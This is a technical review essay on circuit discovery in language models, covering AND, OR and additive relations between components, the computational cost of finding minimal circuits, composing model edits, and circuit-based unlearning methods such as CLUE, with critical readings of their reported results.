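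In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, then searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the scores of the circuits found for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

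The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, since a failure in only one direction can also mean that one circuit contains the other.

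Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues argue that a task can take countless forms, so finding one circuit that controls all of them may be infeasible. However, low overlap alone is weaker evidence than a failed transfer, because a search can pick different edges from a set of interchangeable ones.

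Other results show more sharing across prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions. On average, 73% of the attention heads it identified for a task were the same for both. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped circuits for individual prompts in several languages by similarity. The groups followed sentence template first and language second, so prompts in different languages appear to share mechanisms that also carry some language-specific information.

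Researchers can avoid misleading averages by calculating losses for each prompt before combining them. Rai and colleagues do something similar when they search for circuits, grouping prompts with similar edge scores and then searching within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses because similar scores don't guarantee a shared mechanism.

Results for single prompts can also mislead, because Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, and this ratio becomes extreme when the full model's effect is small. If the model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, the error is 400%, though the difference is only 0.08. If the effects are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is larger, at 0.2, but the error is only 25%. Wu and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures on single prompts come from the measure. Testing each prompt can show that prompts with different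 relations were averaged together, but it can't establish which relation will hold for an untested template.

### Heads, neurons and learned features

Grouping the same neurons differently can turn an AND relation into an OR relation. Take a capability that works if (n₁ AND n₂) OR (n₃ AND n₄), and suppose the four neurons belong to two larger components, P and Q:

| Neurons in P | Neurons in Q | Relation between P and Q |
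|---|---|---|
| n₁, n₂ | n₃, n₄ | OR |
| n₁, n₃ | n₂, n₄ | AND |

In the first row, each component contains a complete route. In the second, each component contains half of each route, so removing either component breaks both routes.

Superposition creates a further problem because one neuron can carry several features. Suppose a model reads feature F as n₁ + n₂ and feature G as n₁ − n₂, and a capability survives if either reading is at least 1. If n₁ = 2 and n₂ = 0, both features equal 2. Deleting either feature leaves the other at 2, so the features have an OR relation. But setting n₁ to zero deletes both features, while setting n₂ to zero changes nothing. A researcher who studied only the features would expect the capability to survive any single removal, even though it depends entirely on n₁.

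On a prompt with F = 2 and G = 0, both neurons have the value 1 and contribute equally to F. Their relation is now additive, at least for the value of F, although the model stores the features in the same way.

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools try to recover features such as F and G, but choosing better units doesn't guarantee a unique logical description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested two formulas for XOR on the same small trained network:

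(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂)

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂)

The first formula ends in an AND gate and the second in an OR gate. Both matched the network perfectly, including when the researchers intervened on the neurons assigned to the intermediate steps. Together, the two formulas matched in 159 different ways. These gates describe the values that neurons compute, not the effects of removing those neurons, but they show that a network's last step can count as either AND or OR depending on which neurons stand for which variable.

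The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of valid interpretations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the researchers trained one network to compute several gates at once, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so the problem may be smaller in them than in toy networks.

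The practical approach is to measure relations between the units that the edit will change. If the edit removes whole heads, the relation between heads predicts its effect, regardless of how the neurons or features inside them are related. The relation between heads may not predict the effect of editing single neurons or directions in the residual stream.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuits

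Measuring every combination of components would reveal majority gates and suppressors without assuming any particular set of relations. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how far algorithms can avoid such an exhaustive search. Their proofs concern MLPs, with neurons as the components. For a single input, they found:

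| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that reproduces the output | NP-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Check that removing any k neurons or fewer from a given group leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete, but feasible for small groups |
| Find a circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it can't lose | Feasible |

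The second task, finding a small cut set, is hard even if the search is limited to very small sets. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 167 billion groups of three, and the proofs make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid a steep increase in computation as the groups get larger. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a set whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is even harder.

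The last task in the table, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible because the circuit needs to contain only one neuron whose removal breaks the behaviour. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the behaviour. An algorithm can find such a removal by repeatedly halving the interval in which it occurs, which takes about ten tests for 1,024 neurons. The other neurons in the resulting circuit may be unnecessary.

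These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that researchers can translate the NP-complete tasks into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that has good solvers.

The third task is the most useful for checking a gate label, because the computation it requires depends mainly on the size of the group. A complete set of tests on a small group, such as Yavuz's 12 neurons, requires no assumption about gates, but it doesn't rule out a backup outside the group.

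## Removing one capability while keeping another

Engineers often edit the same model more than once, for example to remove one piece of knowledge now and another later. If each edit disables a set of components, two edits disable everything in either set, and the damage depends on how those components relate. Suppose one edit disables A₁ and the other disables A₂:

| Relation between A₁ and A₂ | After the first edit | After both |
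|---|---|---|
| AND | Capability lost | No further change |
| OR | Capability intact | Capability lost |
| Additive | Capability partly lost | Capability lost |

An OR-like relation poses a hidden risk to a capability the editor wants to keep, because either component can support it alone. Two engineers could each test their own edit on the original model, find the capability intact, and still lose it by combining the edits. In either order, the capability fails only after the second edit, so that edit appears to be at fault.

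Geneticists call the equivalent effect synthetic lethality, in which knocking out either of two genes is harmless but knocking out both kills the cell or organism. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019) applied the idea to a roundworm with 302 neurons, which form more than 45,000 pairs. Using a mathematical model of how the network controls the worm's muscles, Towlson and Barabási predicted that removing any of just 58 pairs or 46 triplets of neurons would reduce that control. If harmful combinations are as rare in language models, testing a few random pairs of edits would probably miss them.

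### Several interventions on one model

Most edits to language models retrain weights instead of disabling components. When two such edits are made in sequence, the second starts from weights that the first has changed, so the order can matter. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of intervention, mainly on Llama-3 8B. Knowledge editing gives the model new answers to factual questions, unlearning removes hazardous knowledge, and compression deletes weights or stores them less precisely.

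They applied each pair in both orders. If κ₁₂ and κ₂₁ are the success scores for the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1, their two measures are

order-free error = 1 − max(κ₁₂, κ₂₁)

order sensitivity = |κ₁₂ − κ₂₁|

The printed formula for the first uses a minimum, but the accompanying text describes a maximum, and only the maximum fits the published numbers. The table shows how well three unlearning methods combined with factual edits made with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices.

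| Unlearning method | What it does | Order-free error | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Trains the model away from the unwanted text | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | Also trains it to keep its other predictions | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| RMU | Disrupts its internal representation of the unwanted text | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three combinations work perfectly in the better order. In the worse order, none of the edits work with gradient ascent, 44% work with gradient difference, and all of them work with RMU.

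Disabling fixed sets of components would always give an order sensitivity of zero, so these differences come from the training. The measures also leave out how well each intervention works alone, so they can't show whether two interventions interact like AND, OR or additive components. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did find that compression usually makes editing and unlearning less effective, and that a general benchmark can hide such problems. When they combined one pruning method with edits by MEMIT, a method that rewrites selected weight matrices, the order changed edit success by 0.24 but had no measurable effect on scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

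Later results on repeated unlearning are mixed. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that forgetting stayed stable while a Llama-3 8B model unlearned five subjects one after another. But Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, note that successive unlearning tasks often worsen the loss of other abilities. This could happen because each edit removes some of the redundancy that protects those abilities, or because many small losses add up. Applying each edit separately to the original model, then comparing the sum of those losses in ability with the loss from all the edits together, would distinguish the two explanations.

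### Adding and subtracting circuits

If F is a circuit for the unwanted capability and R is a circuit for the wanted one, the obvious edit is to remove F∖R, the components in F but not in R. This edit assumes that circuits can be added and subtracted like sets, and several experiments have tested how far that assumption holds.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols. They found a circuit of neurons for each operation and combined circuits by taking their union. The table gives the accuracy on three operations: "echo" repeats the last symbol, "repeat" writes the string twice, and "reverse" writes it backwards.

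| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Union of the two | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The union can echo although neither circuit can do so alone, as we would expect if echoing needs components from both. But it loses most of the "reverse" ability and some of the "repeat" ability that the original circuits had. This would not happen in a monotone system, where restoring a component never does harm.

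The model may have lost "reverse" because Mondorf and colleagues set every component outside the union to its average on the "repeat" task. This can't explain the loss of "repeat", because its test used those same averages before the union was formed. The only change was that more components were active, so some of the added components must interfere with "repeat".

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) found the same problem in HuBERT, a speech model. They had 39 circuits, each for recognising one vowel or consonant. Plain unions performed worse than the separate circuits, partly because circuits with many weights dominated those with few, and partly because a weight essential to one circuit could be harmful to another. Their solution merges two circuits one weight matrix at a time, and keeps a merger only if each circuit's recognition score stays within 0.02 of its original value.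 The merged system transcribed 64.8% of syllables correctly, against 66.0% for separate circuits. Where a merger fails, each circuit keeps its own version of the matrix, which isn't possible in an edited model because it has only one set of weights.

Subtracting one circuit from another has worked less well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* split pairs of circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks into a shared part and two exclusive parts, then removed each part separately. For five of the six tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was the addition task, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. Circuits made of individual neurons hardly overlapped, except between two closely related sets of science questions, so subtraction may be more useful at that level.

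*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found a clearer division in five models. Circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with circuits for grammar and other language tasks, and mostly couldn't perform those tasks. But the relevant test for editing is whether the model can still do the language tasks after the arithmetic circuit is removed, because a circuit that can't perform a task may still contain a part that the task needs.

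Even with perfect circuits in a monotone system, subtraction can give the wrong edit, because it ignores the relations between components:

| Unwanted capability | Wanted capability | F∖R | Result of removing F∖R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | B AND C | {A} | Success |
| A OR B | B AND C | {A} | The unwanted capability survives through B |
| A AND B | A OR B | Nothing | No change, though removing A alone would succeed |

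An edit can remove the unwanted capability and keep the wanted one exactly when at least one minimal path set of the wanted capability contains no path set of the unwanted one. The most drastic edits that spare the wanted capability keep one of its minimal path sets and remove everything else. If the unwanted capability survives such an edit, the remaining components must include one of its path sets. In the last row, the wanted capability has the path sets {A} and {B}, and neither contains the unwanted capability's path set {A, B}, so an edit exists. In the middle row, the wanted capability's only minimal path set is {B, C}, which contains the unwanted capability's path set {B}, so no edit can succeed.

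### Turning two circuits into one formula

*CLUE* (Chen et al., ICLR 2026) searches for such edits automatically. It starts with a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. It uses Edge Pruning to find a circuit for each set, and compares noising with denoising to label the edges as AND, OR or additive.

Most of the components that Chen and colleagues call "neurons" are whole weight matrices. Zephyr-7B-beta, one of their two models, has 32 layers with seven matrices each (four for attention and three for the MLP block), or 224 in total.

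Every component gets a true-or-false variable, where 1 means "keep" and 0 means "change so that it no longer does its job". A method published by Grigori Tseitin then translates the gates into conjunctive normal form (CNF), the format that most logic solvers accept. A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and a clause is true if at least one of its parts is. If C is the receiver of A and B, the clauses are:

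| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| C = A AND B | (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C) |
| C = A OR B | (A ∨ B ∨ ¬C) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) ∧ (¬B ∨ C) |

For the AND gate, the first clause makes C true if A and B are both true, and the other two make C false if either A or B is false. Tseitin's method keeps formulas short. Multiplying out an OR of 20 two-input AND gates would give 2²⁰ clauses, about a million. Giving each gate its own output variable takes three clauses per AND gate and 21 for the OR gate, or 81 altogether.

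If Φ_f and Φ_r are the clauses for the forget and retain circuits, the full formula is

Φ = Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ ¬output_f ∧ output_r

The last two terms express the goal that the forget circuit must fail and the retain circuit must work. A component that belongs to both circuits has a single variable, so it can't be kept in one and changed in the other.

A satisfiability solver then searches for values that make Φ true. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the cause. Components assigned 1 become retain neurons, and those assigned 0 become forget neurons. If no solution exists, the solver tries to minimize the number of components left in contradiction, and those components become conflict neurons.

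### Two worked examples

In the first example from Chen and colleagues, the unwanted capability needs A AND B, while the wanted one needs A OR B. There are four possible edits:

| A | B | Unwanted: A AND B | Wanted: A OR B | Solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Changing either component works, as long as the other stays unchanged. A is therefore a retain neuron in one solution and a forget neuron in the other, so these labels describe the chosen edit rather than what A does in the model. The formula gives no reason to prefer either solution, but an engineer could choose between them by checking which component matters less for everything else the model does.

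In the second example, the unwanted capability needs A OR B, and the wanted one needs B AND C. Removing the unwanted capability requires A = 0 and B = 0, while keeping the wanted one requires B = 1 and C = 1. A is therefore a forget neuron, C is a retain neuron, and B is a conflict neuron.

Conflict labels can also be arbitrary. If both capabilities need A AND B, no edit can remove one capability while keeping the other, but labeling one component as the conflict is enough. The solver can make A the conflict neuron and keep B, or the reverse.

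The encoding can also report a conflict where none exists. Suppose C receives input from A and B in an AND relation. The unwanted capability needs C, and the wanted one needs A and B but not C. Disabling C would solve the problem. But the clause (¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C) forces C to be 1 whenever A and B are, so the formula has no solution. Two variables for C would fix this, one for whether the component is intact and one for whether it works:

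C works = C is intact AND A works AND B works

The solver could then disable C while its inputs stay intact.

### Additive relations in the formula

Because a true-or-false formula can't express partial contributions, *CLUE* treats an additive gate as OR in the forget circuit (every contributor must go) and as AND in the retain circuit (every contributor must stay). Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect unlearning. That holds if the goal is to remove all of one score and keep all of the other, but a less absolute goal may have a much easier solution. Suppose four components contribute to two capabilities as follows:

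| Component | Share of the unwanted score | Share of the wanted score | Label in *CLUE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | Forget |
| B | 30% | 10% | Conflict |
| C | 10% | 30% | Conflict |
| D | 0% | 60% | Retain |

Removing A and B would eliminate 90% of the unwanted capability and keep 90% of the wanted one. The formula shows only that B and C are in conflict, because it treats small contributions the same as large ones. Solvers that accept weighted sums could use the shares directly, with a limit on how much an edit may reduce the wanted score.

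How *CLUE* treats additive edges matters because they may be the majority. Edge Pruning, the search method that *CLUE* uses, found few AND or OR edges in GPT-2 small. If every gate is additive, the formula requires all components of the forget circuit F to be 0 and all components of the retain circuit R to be 1. The forget neurons are then the set difference F∖R, and the conflict neurons are the components that F and R share. The solver has a choice only if the forget circuit contains AND gates or the retain circuit contains OR gates.

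### Two stages of training

Instead of disabling the chosen components, CLUE retrains them while the rest of the model stays fixed. The first stage trains the forget neurons for one epoch (one pass through the data) on the forget set alone. The second trains the conflict neurons for five epochs on both sets, minimising

loss on the forget set + λ · loss on the retain set, with λ = 1

The forget loss rewards refusals such as "I don't know" instead of the original answers. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the task to be kept.

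In the formula that selected the components, a forget neuron stops working, but after training it may do something new, such as triggering a refusal. A model can learn to refuse while the knowledge remains in components that training didn't change. CLUE leaves every component outside the two circuits unchanged, including any backups that the search missed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found nearly separate circuits for one task, so a single forget circuit may leave out much of what can support a capability.

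### Results on three unlearning tasks

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on Zephyr-7B-beta, using hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and biology from the WMDP benchmark, and on LLaMA2-7B, using harmful answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They combined each forget set with four tasks to keep: resolving pronouns (Winogrande), judging a text's sentiment (SST-2), deciding whether one text implies another (RTE) and evaluating logical expressions (Bool).

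Three baselines retrain the whole model: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and preference optimisation (PO). NPO treats the forget data as examples to avoid, and PO uses the same refusal loss as CLUE. Four others (MEMIT, PCGU, DEPN and WAGLE) first select which weights to change. WAGLE, often the strongest of them, scores every weight by combining its effects on the forget and retain losses.

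With cybersecurity as the forget set and SST-2 as the task to keep, the results were:

| Method | Parameters changed | Forgetting (1 − accuracy) | Retained task | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.445 | 0.727 | 0.624 |
| PO | 100% | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.352 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.384 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.388 |

CLUE caused the most forgetting in 10 of the 12 combinations, and scored highest on the retained task and on general ability in all 12. It also did better than the other selection methods when all of them changed the same proportion of the parameters, from 10% to 90%, so its lead doesn't depend on changing fewer. Another measure of forgetting is how strongly a statistical test suggests that the model never saw the forget data. CLUE scored 0.77 on this measure, higher than the other selection methods but lower than gradient ascent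 (0.94) and NPO (0.96).

WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing would give a forgetting score of 0.75. CLUE came close to that, but the model's general ability score dropped from 0.624 to 0.388. This score is an average over tasks such as science questions, common-sense reasoning and MMLU, which also has four options per question. The edited model scored 0.239 on MMLU, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. So in this setting, we can't tell whether the model forgot about cybersecurity or lost much of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

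The evidence for selective forgetting is better when RTE is the task to keep, because the model scored 0.256 on the cybersecurity questions but 0.407 on MMLU. Its general ability score still fell to 0.436. Across all 12 combinations, CLUE lowered this score by 0.125 to 0.236, while its advantage over WAGLE was 0.004 to 0.047.

Accuracy on the retained tasks often rose far above the original model's, from 0.727 to 0.910 on SST-2 and from 0.729 to 0.992 on Winogrande. Merely preserving a capability would leave its score unchanged, so the second stage must have taught the model these tasks. The model seems to have learned something narrower than the skill itself, because an appendix reports that the same edited model scored only 0.610 on the version of Winogrande in the standard test suite for general ability. The retained-task scores therefore show that training on a task raises performance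 on that task, but they provide little evidence about whether CLUE protected the original mechanism.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of retained tasks from one to ten. As they added tasks, forgetting decreased and general ability increased. The formula predicts the decrease in forgetting, because each extra task adds clauses, which can only reduce the number of solutions.

### Do the gate labels matter?

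CLUE could outperform the other methods because its gates identify the right components, or because of the rest of its design. Chen and colleagues' own ablation experiments changed the design in several ways, again with cybersecurity as the forget set and SST-2 as the task to keep:

| Change to CLUE | Forgetting | Retained task | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the first stage | −0.045 | −0.007 | −0.011 |
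| Train all parameters in the second stage | −0.005 | −0.264 | −0.053 |
| Reverse the two stages | −0.024 | −0.192 | −0.019 |

The first row shows that training the forget neurons separately helps, and the second shows that limiting the final stage to part of the model helps a great deal. Neither row shows that these components were the right ones, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with random sets of the same size. They also didn't shuffle the AND, OR and additive labels and solve the formula again, which would have tested the gates directly.

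Their counts of forget and conflict neurons suggest that shuffling might make little difference. These are the percentages before unlearning, with cybersecurity as the forget set:

| Task to keep | Forget neurons | Conflict neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 15.66% | 32.29% | 47.95% |
| SST-2 | 3.74% | 44.21% | 47.95% |
| RTE | 4.98% | 43.09% | 48.07% |
| Bool | 3.90% | 44.09% | 47.99% |

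The total is almost the same for all four tasks, and it is also about 48% for biology. Plain subtraction would produce this pattern, because every component of the forget circuit would become either a forget neuron or a conflict neuron, depending on the task to keep. If the solver often used AND gates to spare parts of the forget circuit, the total would probably vary more with the task. It does vary for PKU-SafeRLHF, from 44.1% with RTE to 40.3% with Bool, so the gates may have more influence there, or the search may have found different forget circuits.

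A simple control would drop the gates, define the forget neurons as F∖R and the conflict neurons as the overlap of F and R, and run the same two stages of training. If the results matched CLUE's, the benefit would come from comparing two circuits, not from the gates. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues compare CLUE with other methods, but they mainly criticize it for keeping its selection fixed during training.

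*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) includes a control for a different selection method, which chooses the neurons whose activations vary most across the forget set. Running the same selection on the retain set produced lists that shared 27% of their neurons with the forget-set lists in a Llama model, 38% in DeepSeek, 46% in Phi and 59% in Qwen. Most of the selected neurons in Qwen are therefore not specific to the forget set, although the paper concludes that the vast majority of selected neurons are.

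### Working inside the conflict

Conflict neurons made up between two thirds and 92% of the components that CLUE selected for cybersecurity, and about 99% of those it selected for PKU-SafeRLHF with Bool. For most of the selected components, the logic therefore does not cleanly separate the capability to remove from the one to keep, and the result depends on ordinary training with two losses.

Large overlaps also occur in image classifiers. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) sorts their weights by whether they matter for forgetting, retention or both. Weights that matter for both accounted for 59% to 95% of the capacity in use. Deleting only the weights specific to forgetting would change almost nothing, so the paper's method adjusts the shared weights instead.

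Two capabilities that depend on the same components may still be separable. A weight matrix contains millions of numbers, and two capabilities can use different parts of it or different combinations of the same parts. Training can therefore remove one capability and keep the other even when no choice of whole matrices would work. *SIMU* (2025), which restricts unlearning to selected neurons, found slightly better results when it also trained neurons that both the forget and retain sets rely on, although the difference was too small to be conclusive.

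Some methods dispense with labels and deal with the conflict in the gradients, which give the direction of each training step. Xiao, Li and colleagues, in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, put retention first and treat forgetting as secondary. One of their two methods adapts PCGrad, an existing technique for training on several tasks. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget and retain losses. If they point in conflicting directions (g_f · g_r < 0), PCGrad can remove the conflicting part of the forget gradient:

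g_f′ = g_f − (g_f · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

The adjusted gradient is at right angles to g_r, so a small enough step along it barely changes the retain loss. For example, if g_f = (1, 1) and g_r = (−2, 0), then g_f · g_r = −2 and |g_r|² = 4, which gives g_f′ = (1, 1) + ½ · (−2, 0) = (0, 1). The step still reduces the forget loss, but it moves only in the direction where the retain loss has zero slope.

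OR relations can still leave a retained capability fragile. In the toy OR gate, the output stays at 1 as long as the two heads together write at least 1, so with both heads intact the retain gradient is zero and protects neither of them. Unlearning can weaken the heads until their sum falls to 1. The retain gradient reappears only at that point and blocks further damage. The capability passes every test after the edit, but it has lost its redundancy, so the next edit that disables either head will damage it.

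## Whether a map of gates stays valid while the model is trained

CLUE finds its circuits, labels their gates and solves its formula once, before training starts. It then trains the selected components for several epochs. Other editing methods don't label gates, but they also locate the components behind a capability, then train those and freeze the rest. This locate-then-update approach assumes that relations found in the original model still hold while its weights change.

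Even a simple change can break that assumption. Suppose two heads each write 1 to the gate ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2), which outputs 0 up to x = 1 and 1 from x = 2. Training then doubles what each head writes, while the gate itself stays frozen:

| | Output with both heads | With one head | With neither | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 (x = 2) | 0 (x = 1) | 0 | AND |
| After training | 1 (x = 4) | 1 (x = 2) | 0 | OR |

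An engineer using the old map would disable one head and expect the capability to fail, but it would survive. Testing the intact model would not reveal the change, because its output is 1 both before and after. The problem affects only edits that involve training. An edit that just disables components leaves the weights as they were when the researcher measured the relations.

### An earlier warning about location

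Doubts about locating first and editing second are older than the work on gates. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether facts are easiest to change in the layers that seem to store them. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, restored the clean MLP outputs in five adjacent layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. To edit it, they used ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

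rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. One reason tracing added so little is that ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain.

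Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, including erasing a fact. Tracing was most informative for "fact forcing", in which the edit must make the model answer correctly despite a noised subject, as in causal tracing. Even there, the choice of layer predicted the edit's success far better than tracing did.

### Three measures of a changing circuit

Hase and colleagues questioned whether a location is useful even at the time of the edit. *Navigating by Old Maps*, published in May 2026 by the CLUE team and two others, examines whether a location becomes outdated during training and introduces three measures.

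**Circuit distance** compares the effect I(e) of corrupting each edge e before and after training:

circuit distance = Σ |I_before(e) − I_after(e)|

The paper also rescales the result to make tasks comparable. In the two-head example, the effect of removing either head drops from 1 to 0, so the distance before rescaling is 2. But two additive heads whose contributions each grow from 1 to 2 also give a distance of 2, although their relation hasn't changed.

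**Circuit stability** measures whether different data give the same circuit. It is the correlation between two rankings of all edges by their effects, each computed on a random sample of 20% of the task's data. A value near 1 means that the two rankings are nearly the same.

**Circuit conflict** is the size of the smallest set of clauses that cannot all be true, where the clauses come from CLUE's translation of circuits. If the unwanted capability needs A OR B and the wanted one needs B AND C, removing the first requires ¬B and keeping the second requires B. The smallest such set is {¬B, B}, so the conflict is 2.

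The paper treats a higher conflict value as more interference between tasks, which doesn't quite follow from this definition. If a second shared component caused a separate clash of the same kind, the smallest clashing set would still contain two clauses. Conversely, a single clash that runs through a long chain of gates could give a high value.

None of the three measures counts how many edges keep their AND, OR or additive label, so they show that circuits change but give only indirect evidence about whether the gates change.

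### Attention moves more than MLP blocks

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B using 15 datasets. In most runs, the model had to learn a target task while keeping its ability to answer the science questions in OpenBookQA. They measured the circuits repeatedly over ten epochs, treating individual weight matrices as the components.

Training all parameters changed the circuits on every task. The table shows results for two tasks that rely mainly on attention (continuing a repeated sequence and reversing a list) and two that test factual knowledge. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁵.

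| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reverse | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention circuits moved two to three times as far as MLP circuits. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because MLP blocks have more parameters and what they store changes less easily. The comparison is fair only if the distances are averaged over edges. The printed formula is a sum, which would inflate the attention distance because Mistral-7B has thousands of attention matrices when divided by head but only 64 of the MLP matrices studied. The MLP distance was also slightly larger than the attention distance (0.95 against 0.89) on one task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

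Circuits moved even when the model had little left to learn. Chen and colleagues selected examples from three tasks that the model already answered perfectly, and training still produced attention distances of 0.80 to 1.06. Circuits also moved more when the model had more capabilities to preserve. With induction as the target, the attention distance grew from 1.43 with no retained task to 1.85 with ten.

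Some of this movement may be measurement noise, since the stability scores show that two samples of data can rank the edges differently even in the same model. Comparing the rankings from two samples before training would give a baseline distance to subtract from the measured movement.

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) also found a difference between attention and MLP blocks, this time during pre-training. It tracked the components that OLMo-7B used to recall facts across 40 checkpoints and the final model. Attention heads changed roles most often, and MLP blocks were more stable. Of the heads specialised for particular answers in either the last intermediate checkpoint or the final model, only 20% were specialised in both. But the model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens between those two points, far more than an edit would use.

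### Located components against random ones

If circuits move, training only the components in the old circuit may freeze ones that the new circuit needs. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing three ways to fine-tune Mistral-7B:

- **Free:** train every component.
- **Located:** train only the components in the circuit found beforehand.
- **Random:** train equally many random components, with the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices.

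The random control separates the benefit of choosing the right components from the benefit of training fewer. On arithmetic, with training limited to 800 components (about a fifth of the total), located and random training both beat free training, but located training did not do substantially better than random. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer components, not from choosing the ones in the circuit.

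They then compared the three methods on two unlearning tasks. One was to forget hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark, which relies more on MLP blocks, and the other was to forget induction, which relies on attention. Forgetting is again 1 minus accuracy, and retention is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Task to forget | Training | Forgetting | Retention | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Free | 0.685 | 0.467 | 1,055 |
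| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 1,242 |
| WMDP-Bio | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 1,091 |
| Induction | Free | 0.873 | 0.324 | 1,233 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 | 1,153 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 | 1,129 |

Locating components improved forgetting over the random control by 0.020 for biology but only 0.003 for induction. Chen and colleagues conclude that the success of earlier methods was partly an "illusion of effectiveness". Researchers had mostly tested those methods on factual knowledge, where the MLP circuits change little and the old map remains useful.

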